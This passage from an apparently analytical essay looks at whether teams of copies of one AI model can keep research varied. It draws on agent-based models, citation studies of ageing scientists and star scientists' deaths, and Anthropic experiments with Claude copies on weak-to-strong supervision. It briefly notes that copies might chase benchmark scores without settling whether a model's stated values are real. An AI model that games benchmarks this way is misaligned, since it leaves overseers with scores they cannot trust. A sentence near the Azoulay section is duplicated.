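Copies have another problem, however they communicate, because they may all start with the same belief. Zollman draws each researcher's starting belief at random between 0 and 1, so all ten members of a group start out doubting the new treatment in only about one run in 1,000. If ten copies shared a single belief drawn this way, they would all start out doubting it in half of the runs. In those runs, none of them would try the treatment, so they would have no results to share.

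### Searching a landscape of approaches

Researchers in Kitcher's and Zollman's models choose from a short list of options, while those in Weisberg and Muldoon's model search for approaches that nobody has listed. They search a landscape made up of a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, which is a combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat and worthless apart from two hills, and researchers can see only the squares near their own.

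Weisberg and Muldoon compare "followers", who prefer squares that others have already visited, with "mavericks", who avoid them. Ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, in 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches that the group explored from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks prompt followers to explore more. Because being a maverick presumably takes more resources, they recommended a few mavericks among many followers.

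Much of this came from programming errors. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that the code had a "greater than or equal to" where there should have been a "greater than". As a result, lone followers on flat ground stepped back and forth between two squares forever. With the error fixed, ten followers found both peaks in 79% of runs and ten mavericks in 75%. Mavericks also did not lead followers to explore more. A hundred followers explored 23% of the worthwhile squares without mavericks and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. All of the group's improvement came from squares that the mavericks explored.

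The part of this critique most useful for thinking about copies is its distinction between *epistemic coordination*, in which researchers work on different projects, and *cognitive diversity*, in which they have different ways of choosing projects. People call both the division of cognitive labour. Alexander and colleagues point out that the scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models all choose in essentially the same way and still spread out. A uniform population can also search a landscape well. Alexander and colleagues tested agents that all swerved away from anyone nearby and had a small chance of guessing the way uphill. A hundred of these agents typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for a hundred mavericks. So copies with identical taste can coordinate well if each knows where the others are working.

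How far this applies to real research depends on the landscape. Alexander and colleagues also tested landscapes on which the value of one choice depends on many others. Where similar approaches had unrelated values, agents that adopted one another's improvements did no better than agents that worked alone, because a change that helps one project may harm another. On smoother landscapes, adopting improvements cut the search from nearly 1,000 steps to about 280 in one comparison. Nobody knows which kind of landscape alignment research has.

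Later models have restored part of the case for variety. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) argues that the original landscape model relied on implausible assumptions and presents a new one in which explorers and followers help each other, with some restrictions. *Better than Best* finds that groups do better when members copy any solution that improves on their own than when they all copy the best one available. Copying the best can lock the whole group into a mediocre solution before anyone has looked for a better one.

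### Can a varied team beat the best researchers?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for variety in 2004. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, describes it as a "diversity trumps ability" result. Hong and Page support the claim with a theorem and a computer experiment, in which a random team from a large pool of limited problem-solvers typically did better than a team of the pool's best.

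In the theorem, agents take turns improving a solution until none of them can improve it further. Hong and Page assume that every agent sometimes gets stuck, that one kind of agent is the best on average, and that for any imperfect solution someone in the pool can improve on it. They draw a very large number of agents at random, allowing repeats. A large enough random team contains every kind of agent, so it always reaches the best solution. The team of top performers from the draw consists entirely of copies of the best agent, so it gets stuck wherever that agent does.

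Arithmetic gives the same result. If the best agent solves 80% of problems, nine duplicates solve the same 80%. Three weaker agents that each solve half the problems, and fail independently of one another, together solve 87.5%.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem assumes its conclusion. Hong and Page suppose that every imperfect solution can be improved by someone and that the random team includes everyone, so the random team's success follows immediately. The theorem gives no reason to think that a real team will have a member who can get past each obstacle. The top team loses only because the procedure fills it with duplicates. This duplication is a serious weakness if the theorem is meant to describe human experts, who differ from one another. It matters much less for copies of one model, which resemble the losing team fairly closely, although sampling and instructions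 give them some variety.

### Different models, or only different instructions?

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on all these models to argue that deep breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from a single superintelligent one. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse groups search more widely, take longer to settle on a wrong answer, and can include both cautious and bold members. They illustrate the second benefit with peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that hypothesis almost stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it until decisive evidence for it arrived in the 1980s. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI agents to get such benefits more easily than people do, because agents with different methods don't irritate one another.

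It is less clear whether the argument requires different models. Singer and Garzino Demo write that it isn't "good enough" to prompt one model to play devil's advocate, because the critic has the same gaps in its training data as the agent it criticises. But they also write that copies of one model can provide the benefits of diversity if one copy is told to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. They rank differences in training data and architecture as the deepest kind of diversity.

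Much of the argument still applies when all the researchers are copies of one model. A lab could have kept work on the bacterial theory of ulcers going simply by assigning one copy to it and not letting the others persuade that copy to stop. Different instructions can also make some copies cautious and others bold. In the two-programme example, assignment alone raises the chance of success from 58% to 81%. Anthropic's experience also supports assigning work, since even vague starting points made its copies more productive.

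Giving copies different instructions helps much less with checking results. If a model wrongly believes that some test detects deception, nine copies with different personas may all approve a result that depends on that test. A model trained on other data might object, though Singer and Garzino Demo don't measure how often it would. Models that learned from much the same internet text may also share the mistake.

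How widely the copies search depends on whether some instruction can lead them to ideas they would otherwise miss. Suppose there are three research programmes, with a 45% chance that A is right, 30% for B and 25% for C, and no instruction leads the model to think of C. Ten copies, divided as well as possible between A and B, succeed 61% of the time, compared with 68% if they also knew about C. For 100 copies, the figures are 75% and nearly 100%. The gap is larger for the bigger team because A and B already have all the labour they can use. If the copies are able to work on C, the lab may need only one person or one different model to suggest it, rather than a second workforce.

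## Productivity and originality over human research careers

Counting a researcher's papers each year can't show whether they are running out of ideas, because the same rise and fall in output could have several causes. Recent studies therefore also try to measure how good or original the papers are, using databases of millions of papers and the citations between them. These studies seem to reach conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

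### Novelty rises with experience and disruption falls

In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (2026), Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans followed 12.5 million scientists who published at least three works between 1960 and 2020. They measured how two kinds of originality varied with academic age, the number of years since a scientist's first publication. As Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a paper is *novel* if it draws on areas that earlier papers rarely cited together. It is *disruptive* if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work.

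Novelty rose with academic age and disruption fell. The work scientists cited also grew older, by about one month for each year of their careers. An earlier version of the study, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), reported that the average age of a scientist's references rose from eight years to twelve over the first four decades of a career. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper a scientist cites most over their career typically came out two years before their own first publication.

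The opposite trends in novelty and disruption may partly reflect the same change. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that, across 41 million articles, those with more unusual combinations of references scored lower on disruption. Within 2,461 papers that existed in more than one version, disruption also fell when the references became more unusual. So a scientist who draws on more and more areas would tend to score lower on disruption without having become more timid.

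### Which causes of intellectual ageing apply to AI

Some of the proposed causes don't apply to an AI agent. Senior scientists spend time on leadership, administration and reviewing, which leaves less for reading. Famous ones also face pressure to repeat themselves, which Evans compares to fans wanting an ageing musician to play the old hits. In the 2022 data, the references of scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years aged faster than those of late bloomers. A copy has no audience to please, but it may still get stuck on an early success if the notes it reads at the start of every session show one method far ahead of the rest.

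Accumulated work is a cause that applies more directly to AARs. Wu told Chemistry World that older researchers are less disruptive because they build on what they have already done instead of pursuing new lines of research. An AAR with a long memory file could do the same.

A model's knowledge also becomes outdated, and much faster than a human researcher's. If a model cited only what it learned in training, its references would age by twelve months a year, about twelve times the human rate. Access to a search engine helps, and most models are replaced before the gap gets very wide. But a model still has to judge which new papers are worth following, and it learned to judge from older ones.

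Older scientists also pass on their preferences when they review papers. Wu and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions and found that older reviewers push authors towards older references. If copies review one another's work, no reviewer is younger than the author, and they all favour the same literature.

Biological ageing can't affect a model, and it doesn't seem to fully explain how people's research changes over their careers. Cui, Wu and Evans found that scientists who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work than their peers, though none of these things reverses ageing. The researchers could not identify the cause, and people who keep up with new work may be more likely to move.

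### What the disruption index counts

The results on disruption rest on one formula. Take a paper and look at the later papers that cite it or its references. Let *N*ᵢ be the number that cite only the paper, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ)/(*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ).

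*D* runs from −1 to 1. If 20 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 70 cite only the references, *D* is 0.1.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that this formula doesn't measure what a paper discovered. A paper cited only three times, twice by papers that don't also cite its references, scores 0.33, though nobody would call it a breakthrough. Scientists cite for many reasons, including persuasion, so a change in who cites what should be treated as only a bibliographic change unless there is evidence that it reflects something more.

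Citing habits alone can move the index substantially. Suppose each paper that cites a given paper has a 2% chance of also citing any particular one of that paper's references. If the original paper has 10 references, 18% of the citing papers will also cite at least one of them, and if it has 50, 64% will. Leaving out *N*ₖ, the index is 0.63 with the short list and −0.27 with the long one, even if the two papers contain the same idea. Scientists whose reference lists grew longer over their careers would therefore seem to become less disruptive.

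Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed Cui and colleagues' data on countries. The original study contrasted younger, more disruptive scientific workforces, such as those of China and India, with older ones in the United States and Britain. But the countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), which the published chart did not label. India ranked 26th with 34.3% and China 66th with 26.9%. The average academic age was similar in Iraq (5.2 years), Nigeria (5.5) and China (5.4), so youth does not explain China's lower share.

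Larrègue and Gingras doubt that anyone believes Iraq and Nigeria lead the world in scientific breakthroughs. They suggest that the disruption index may reflect citing habits in small or underfunded research systems. The ten most disruptive countries had 2,608 authors on average, compared with 40,348 in the ten least disruptive. Or the index may reflect researchers citing local work in place of internationally known work. An Iraqi paper on irrigation, for example, might cite regional reports that few foreign researchers read. Foreign papers that cite it would leave out those reports, so the Iraqi paper would count as disruptive.

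This is a strong argument against ranking countries by the index, but a weaker one against the result on age. An index that can't compare Iraq with the United States could still track one American's career if their citing habits stayed the same. But Cui and colleagues' own results show that scientists cite older work in more unusual combinations as they gain experience.

The index does seem to reflect importance to some extent. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, report average scores of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers and 0.040 for papers in general. Funk helped devise the index, and all three were defending their 2023 finding that science has become much less disruptive since 1945. Vincent Holst and colleagues had attributed that decline largely to papers recorded as having no references, which score the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites them.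 Park and colleagues reply that the decline remains without those papers, and that Holst's data included books that aren't research, such as 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes the exchange as fractious and unsettled.

That dispute is about change across decades, but it could also affect studies of ageing. Databases may have missed more of the references in papers that scientists with 40-year careers wrote early on. Unless a study compares papers from the same year, those gaps would make young scientists look more disruptive than they were.

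*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tried several related indices and found that all of them fell with academic age, with the disruption measures falling most. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one formula. But these indices also count citations, so the finding doesn't answer Larrègue and Gingras's objection. The evidence that scientists come to cite older work is much stronger than the evidence that they lose the ability to overturn it.

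### Disruption that lasts

A paper can also displace earlier work and then be displaced itself. Deng, Gu and colleagues note in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* that highly disruptive papers aren't necessarily milestones and may receive very few citations. In October 2026, a team including An Zeng, one of Deng's co-authors, published a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. The team identified highly disruptive papers, then checked how far later work had displaced them.

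Wang (2026), in the Chinese news article *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, reports that the chance of publishing a highly disruptive paper fell over a career, but the chance of publishing one that stayed disruptive rose from about 1% at the start to about 2.2% after 40 years. Experience may help people recognise which new ideas will hold up, and an AAR might gain a similar ability from a good record of past failures.

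But Wang's sources propose mostly social causes. Senior scientists get citations, media attention and funding more easily, which helps keep their papers prominent. A young scientist with a bold idea may invite a famous colleague to sign the paper. Neither would happen to copies of one model. Sam Arts of KU Leuven, commenting on the study, cautions that a paper's survival in the citation network is not the same as lasting intellectual influence.

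### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. If older scientists hold on to older ideas, ending mandatory retirement should have led American scientists to cite older work. Cui and colleagues compared the references in American and British papers and concluded that the change caused a lasting shift towards older literature.

The measured effect was small and brief. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference between the two countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. The analysis also did not measure researchers' ages directly, only the time since their first publication.

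Larrègue and Gingras also compared the two countries in a second database, Web of Science, where the average age of references between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. In Cui and colleagues' own data, a modest gap between the countries opened around 1989, five years before the mandatory retirement rule ended. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none scores higher on disruption than the United States.

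The claim would still lack support if the effect were slow. Ending mandatory retirement adds professors over 70 gradually, so the gap should have kept growing after 1999, but there is almost no gap in the Web of Science data. The retirement data are therefore weak evidence about whether replacing old researchers renews a field's ideas, and even weaker evidence about replacing an old model. The deaths of leading scientists provide a better test.

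### Average quality can fall while the best work does not

*Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) uses a more familiar measure of quality, the number of citations an article receives. It covers 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. In biomedicine the first author usually does the experiments, and the last author runs the laboratory.

When articles by researchers with different amounts of experience are compared, citations rise with experience and then fall. But weaker researchers tend to leave science early, so strong researchers make up a larger share of the experienced group. To account for this, Yu and colleagues compared each researcher's earlier and later articles in the same role, as first or last author. In this comparison, citations per article fell throughout the career. Articles by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than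 those by the most experienced, a difference equal to 65% of the average. For last authors, the difference was 14 citations, or 48%.

Departures from science can hide a decline among those who stay. Suppose half of all young scientists average 40 citations per article and the other half average 10. The weaker half later quit, and the stronger half slip to 30. The average rises from 25 for young scientists to 30 for older ones, so experience seems to help, even though the scientists who stayed got worse.

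Copies start with equal ability, but the same illusion could appear in a lab's records. If a lab stops its worst-performing runs every week and averages the rest, the average may rise even while every surviving run finds less and less. To detect that decline, the lab would have to compare each run's results with its own earlier results.

It is less clear why the quality of a researcher's articles falls. Experienced authors used fewer new concepts, cited older and less influential work, and drew on fewer fields. The evidence on concepts comes from titles and abstracts, so it doesn't depend on how anyone cites. But these differences explained little of the fall in citations, which suggests that outdated knowledge is not the main cause. Supervising more junior researchers didn't seem to explain it either, because the decline was the same after adjusting for the number of papers a researcher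 co-wrote.

Several causes remain possible, and the data do not distinguish between them. Some could also affect an AAR, such as a shrinking stock of good ideas, as in Simonton's model, or attachment to old ideas, while declining mental abilities could not affect an AAR.

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2016. They studied physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no long gaps. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. Yu and colleagues note that the same random pattern appeared in chemistry, ecology, economics, neuroscience and cognitive psychology.

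Both results can be true because one concerns the average paper and the other the best. Suppose 5% of a scientist's papers are hits with 200 citations each, both early and late in the career. The other 95% get 20 citations each early on and 10 each later. The average then falls from 29 to 19.5, but every paper has the same chance of being a hit, so the best one could come at any point in the career. Yu and colleagues' data fit this pattern fairly well, since the quality of researchers' best work changed little over their careers.

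If a researcher's best paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, it is more likely to appear in years when they publish more. For example, if 40 of someone's 100 papers come out in one decade, there is a 40% chance that the best one does too. Yu and colleagues found that researchers publish most 21 to 25 years into their careers. Sinatra and colleagues looked only at scientists who had stayed in research, so the two studies covered different people and their findings may not need a common explanation.

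Sinatra and colleagues' result implies that if each attempt has the same chance of being a hit, a thousand times as many attempts should produce a thousand times as many hits. This may not carry over to copies of one model, which may keep having the same idea, whereas the physicists in the study were different people who learned new things between papers. Someone also has to recognise the hits. An automatic score can pick out the best 5% of a million results with very little effort, but without one, people would have to read about 20 papers to find each hit.

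### The costs of staying and of moving

A person's most successful works often come close together. Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied these bursts of high-impact work, or hot streaks, among artists, film directors and scientists. Before a hot streak, people tended to try a variety of styles or topics, and once it began they concentrated on fewer. The sequence of exploring and then concentrating mattered, and neither was enough by itself.

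A simple model shows why the order matters. A researcher has 24 months and can try out any number of directions for a month each, producing nothing in the meantime. Each direction has a value between 0 and 1, drawn at random, and this is what it will yield per month from then on. The researcher then stays with the best. After trying *k* directions, the expected total is

(24 − *k*) × *k*/(*k* + 1).

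The best plan is to try four directions and stay with the best of them for the remaining 20 months, which yields 16. Settling on the first direction yields 11.5 on average, and trying 12 yields 11.1.

People who succeed early may stop exploring too soon. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) reports that scientists whose hot streak came in the first fifth of their careers produced less disruptive work than those who had it later, and tended to keep to one style. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that scientists who keep exploring across fields remain innovative throughout their careers, while specialists decline. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of exploring, because scientists who like to change fields might have stayed inventive anyway.

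Hill and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further scientists and inventors moved from their previous work, the less impact their new papers and patents had. This penalty also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew people into new areas, so struggling researchers changing fields don't fully explain it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because impact and disruption are different. *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (2023) found that within the careers of physicists and computer scientists, more disruptive papers generally attracted fewer citations, although the most disruptive papers were well cited. Someone who changes field may therefore lose citations and still do more original work.

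A copy should be able to switch research areas more easily than a person can, because it has no reputation or contacts to leave behind and already knows something about most fields from training. It would still lose the use of code and notes written for the old problem, and its abilities may be worse in the new area. Accumulated memory therefore makes an AAR more productive in its current area but less inclined to leave it.

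Copies can also explore different directions at the same time. In the model, 24 copies could try 24 directions in the first month and then all work on the best one, yielding about 22 per copy over the two years. But if their shared taste led them to try only two directions, each copy would yield about 15, less than the 16 for one person who tried four.

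## What happens to a field when its leaders leave or stay

Ending mandatory retirement changed American universities gradually and all at the same time, which makes its effects hard to see. The effects of a leading scientist's death are easier to see because it changes only a few small fields, on a known date. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used 452 such deaths to test the physicist Max Planck's idea that opponents of a new theory rarely change their minds, and that the theory wins because they die and younger people grow up with it.

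### The deaths of 452 leading scientists

All 452 were life scientists from roughly the top 5% of their profession, judged by criteria such as funding, citations and prizes. They died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still publishing or holding grants. For each article a star's laboratory produced in the star's last five years, Azoulay and colleagues collected the articles that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, rates as closest in content, and treated each collection as a small subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, had 72 related articles. PubMed matches articles by their words and subject headings, so a subfield could include people who had never met the star.

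This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. In this design, called difference-in-differences, economists measure how much each group changed after the date of the death and attribute only the difference between the two changes to the death. Suppose output falls from 10 articles a year to 8 in the comparison subfields, and from 10 to 8.7 in the subfields that lost a star. Output in the second group is then about 9% larger than it would have been if the star had lived. In the real data, output in both groups also declined, after peaking about two years before the death, so the deaths mainly slowed the decline.

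After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, so total output rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over the following years, and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

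The additional articles were unusually well cited. Non-collaborators published 38% more articles that ended up in the most cited 1% for their year, and 26% more in the next 4%. The number of their articles in the less cited half hardly changed.

Most of the additional work came from outsiders, who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily young. They worked on the subfield's central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of articles citing none of the subfield's earlier work rose by 14%, while the number citing some of it did not rise. The newcomers also cited more recent research. They didn't usually overturn what the star had believed. Their papers did not score as highly disruptive on an index like the one Cui and colleagues used, and Azoulay and colleagues describe many small revolutions rather than one large one.

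The deaths didn't increase the total amount of research. The newcomers published no more than before, so they must have written fewer papers in other subfields, and nobody knows how valuable the unwritten papers would have been.

### Why the outsiders had stayed away

Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block rivals' grants or papers. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues instead favour the explanation that outsiders saw little point in challenging a luminary. Non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, but by only about 4% after the death of one with fewer.

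Deterrence seems to explain that pattern better than the simpler possibility that a star's laboratory closes, leaving questions unanswered and grant money available, and that a bigger star leaves more of both. That possibility doesn't explain why outsiders moved in when the star's established competitors knew the subfield better. However, as Azoulay and colleagues stress, the comparisons between more and less eminent stars are only correlations, and the stars' subfields may have differed in other ways.

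 the comparisons between more and less eminent stars are only correlations, as Azoulay and colleagues stress, and their subfields may have differed in other ways.

The people a star left behind could also keep outsiders out of a subfield. Among the more eminent stars, non-collaborators' output rose by 14% where co-authors formed a loose network and by 7% where they formed tight cliques. It rose by 22% where the subfield's articles covered a wider range of topics and by 7% where they were closely related. Where more of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, non-collaborators' output did not measurably rise. Most of these differences are too uncertain to rely on individually, but all six comparisons of this kind went in the same direction.

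In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the abstract of the published version omits this conclusion. The published version adds that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The deaths of older stars made little difference, so elderly leaders who hold on to control don't seem to be the main problem. Perhaps the oldest stars no longer dominated their subfields.

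Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of research. In fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it probably favour insiders. Fields in which people work alone may change more easily, and it is unclear whether the findings apply to industry at all. Automated alignment research takes place largely in companies and needs scarce computing power, so a lab can learn very little from the 8.6% figure. The mechanism is more useful because it can operate without anyone intending to exclude newcomers.

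### Do older scientists resist new theories?

Direct tests of Planck's idea have mostly gone against it. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) examined how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. The few who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. Among the large majority who had accepted it by then, however, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, also reports a study of 78 scientists' written opinions between 1859 and 1869, in which age had no influence. Azoulay and colleagues count a 1995 study by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker among the tests that gave Planck little support.

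In geology, older scientists were sometimes quicker to accept a new theory. Peter Messeri (1988) studied when 96 North American earth scientists came to accept that the continents move. Those who accepted it by 1963, when most colleagues still thought the view disreputable, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, younger scientists converted faster. Messeri argued that supporting a controversial theory is a professional risk that senior scientists are better able to take. Copies don't face that risk, so neither result necessarily applies to them.

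Younger scientists seem quicker to take up the smaller new ideas of everyday research. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that those by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Pairing a young first author with an older, more experienced last author also helped.

These findings are compatible with the results on leaders' deaths. Azoulay and colleagues point out that scientists lose a lot by ignoring a great new theory once the evidence supports it, while leaders have more influence over what gets done in ordinary research. The historical tests also cover only theories that were eventually accepted. If a leader's presence had discouraged anyone from developing a rival theory, there would be no reception to study.

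A star scientist can deter outsiders without being stubborn. Herskowitz might have welcomed a newcomer with a different approach to yeast, but a newcomer who expected to lose the competition would never have entered the field. Copies that respond perfectly to evidence could get stuck in the same way, like the researchers in Zollman's model who all start out doubting the new treatment.

### Crowded fields and AI-assisted science

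A field can also become stuck without a dominant person. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to already famous papers, and the list of most cited papers changed less. They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on work they know, and that when many new ideas arrive together, none gets enough attention.

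Thousands of copies could turn a small field into a very large one within weeks. They can read much faster than people, which should help, but they still have to choose which findings to show the next copy. If they choose by how often earlier copies used a finding, the same papers will remain the most used.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how AI affects the breadth of research. The researchers used a language model to find which of 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 applied AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

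Collectively, their work covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used another model to place each paper at a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. By a second measure, AI papers were also spread less evenly across the space.

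Papers that followed up the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work around one popular result without building on each other's work. Some pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were extremely close in subject, which suggests duplication.

The narrowing is probably real but difficult to interpret. The estimate barely changed between versions of the study, from 4.96% in Hao and colleagues' preprint to 4.63% later, while the estimated advantage in the number of papers went from 67% to about threefold. But the study compares batches of papers, not science with AI and science without it. If AI helps people write many more papers, science as a whole may cover more ground even if each batch covers less. The study also can't establish that AI caused the narrowing, and most of the AI in its data was conventional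 machine learning, not agents that choose their own projects.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that papers using AI are more novel and more cited. Both results can be true. If a hundred biologists each apply the same new kind of neural network to proteins, every paper may combine ideas in a way that was rare until recently, while the hundred papers together cover a very narrow range of topics.

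For alignment research, the likely cause of the narrowing matters more than its size. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of AI research on a topic was related to the availability of data, but hardly at all to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the University of Chicago's summary of the study, describes "collective hill-climbing" on popular problems. Automated alignment research could similarly be drawn towards tasks whose success a program can score. Copies might then improve scores on a sycophancy benchmark thousands of times while doing little to establish whether a model's stated values are its real ones.

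### What could dominate a team of copies

A leaderboard could discourage copies from pursuing new methods, even though no copy has a reputation that could intimidate the others. Suppose the leading method scores 70 after long refinement. A new method scores 50 at first and gains two points with each further attempt, so it overtakes the leader after 11 more attempts. A copy that gives every new idea only five more attempts will abandon this one at 60 and return to the leading method. A thousand copies with the same limit will all do this unless they build on one another's attempts. Each makes the same calculation as a biologist who decides not to compete with a famous laboratory.

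A *shared survey*, a summary of the field that every copy reads before starting, can have a subtler influence. It determines which questions look central and which look settled. If the copies that wrote it had all used one method, it will probably describe the open problems in that method's terms. Code and tests written for the method, like a star's surviving collaborators, continue to favour the old approach after the team has officially dropped it.

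The *default method* is whatever the model tends to propose when nobody suggests anything. It comes from the model's weights, so a lab can't remove it by deleting a leaderboard or rewriting a survey. The technique behind nearly all the sycophancy methods in Chen and colleagues' study may be a default method, although a shared record of scores could also explain why so many of them used it.

Removing the dominant method may help a team of copies less than a star's death helps a human field. After a star's death, the new work came from outsiders who knew other literatures and had been working on other problems. A team of copies has no such people. In Azoulay and colleagues' terms, it consists entirely of collaborators, whose output fell after the star died. The fall might be smaller for copies, since they would lose only a method and not a colleague's skills, funding and contacts. But to get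 a similar rise in new work, a lab would have to find outsiders.

### Is a new model an outsider?

Replacing the model is the nearest equivalent of a change of generation in a human field. A human field loses its leaders one at a time, and their students and friends remain, whereas every copy of an old model can leave on the day a lab switches to a new one. However, the leaderboard, the survey, the code and the tests all stay unless someone removes them. A new model that begins by reading them is like a newcomer who joins a star scientist's laboratory after the scientist has died.

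Like the outsiders in biomedicine, a new model usually draws on more recent work than its predecessor. Whether it also draws on different sources depends on how the lab trained it. The lab may have trained it directly on the old model's answers or used the old model to grade the new model's answers. The training data may also include papers and code that the old model wrote. Each of these makes the new model more like the star's student than an outsider.

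A simple calculation shows how training on a predecessor's work could narrow a model's ideas. Suppose a model tries method A 60% of the time, and A succeeds twice as often as the alternatives. If the lab trains the successor only on successful attempts, and the successor copies their proportions, it will try A

(0.6 × 2)/(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75%

of the time. The next model will try A 86% of the time, and the one after that 92%. Three replacements have then made the research less varied than it was at the start.

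The result changes if the successor also learns from other work. Suppose half of its examples come from the old model's successes and half from human research, in which A appears 30% of the time. The first successor will try A about 53% of the time, and later ones will settle at around 47%, which is below the original 60% but still well above the human share.

Concentrating on A is sensible if A is better. The danger of wrongly favoring A is greatest when the team developed its measure of success while working on A. Each generation of models would then learn to prefer A because A does well on a test that suits it, and a new copy of the latest model would choose A without having seen the old notes.

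Models also differ from human generations in that a new one is often much more capable than the last, which favours replacement. Young scientists are no more intelligent than the people they succeed, so what they add must come mostly from different knowledge, tastes and commitments. Even if a new model shares its predecessor's taste, it may finish a project that the old model could not, or notice sooner that an approach is failing. Anthropic's test on unproductive detours supports this, but a model that better judges the next step in a project won't necessarily start a different one. A more capable model with the same taste may run out of the same ideas sooner.

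## Experiments with copies of one model doing alignment research

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 had teams of copies work on alignment problems and recorded the kinds of ideas they tried. The studies provide more direct evidence about copies than human careers do, but their results seem to disagree. In the April study, copies crowded into a few approaches unless someone sent them in different directions, and the crowded team made less progress. In the August study, most teams concentrated heavily on one method, and starting them in different directions did not raise their scores.

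### Nine copies on one problem

Wen and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. If models become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for people. It labeled training examples, often incorrectly, and the copies of Claude had to find ways to train a larger model from those labels so that it outperformed the small one. The larger model's main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

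The score is the *performance gap recovered*,

(student − teacher)/(ideal student − teacher),

where the ideal student is the same larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ideal student 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days. The copies had advantages in this comparison because they worked for a total of 800 hours, could invent new methods, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

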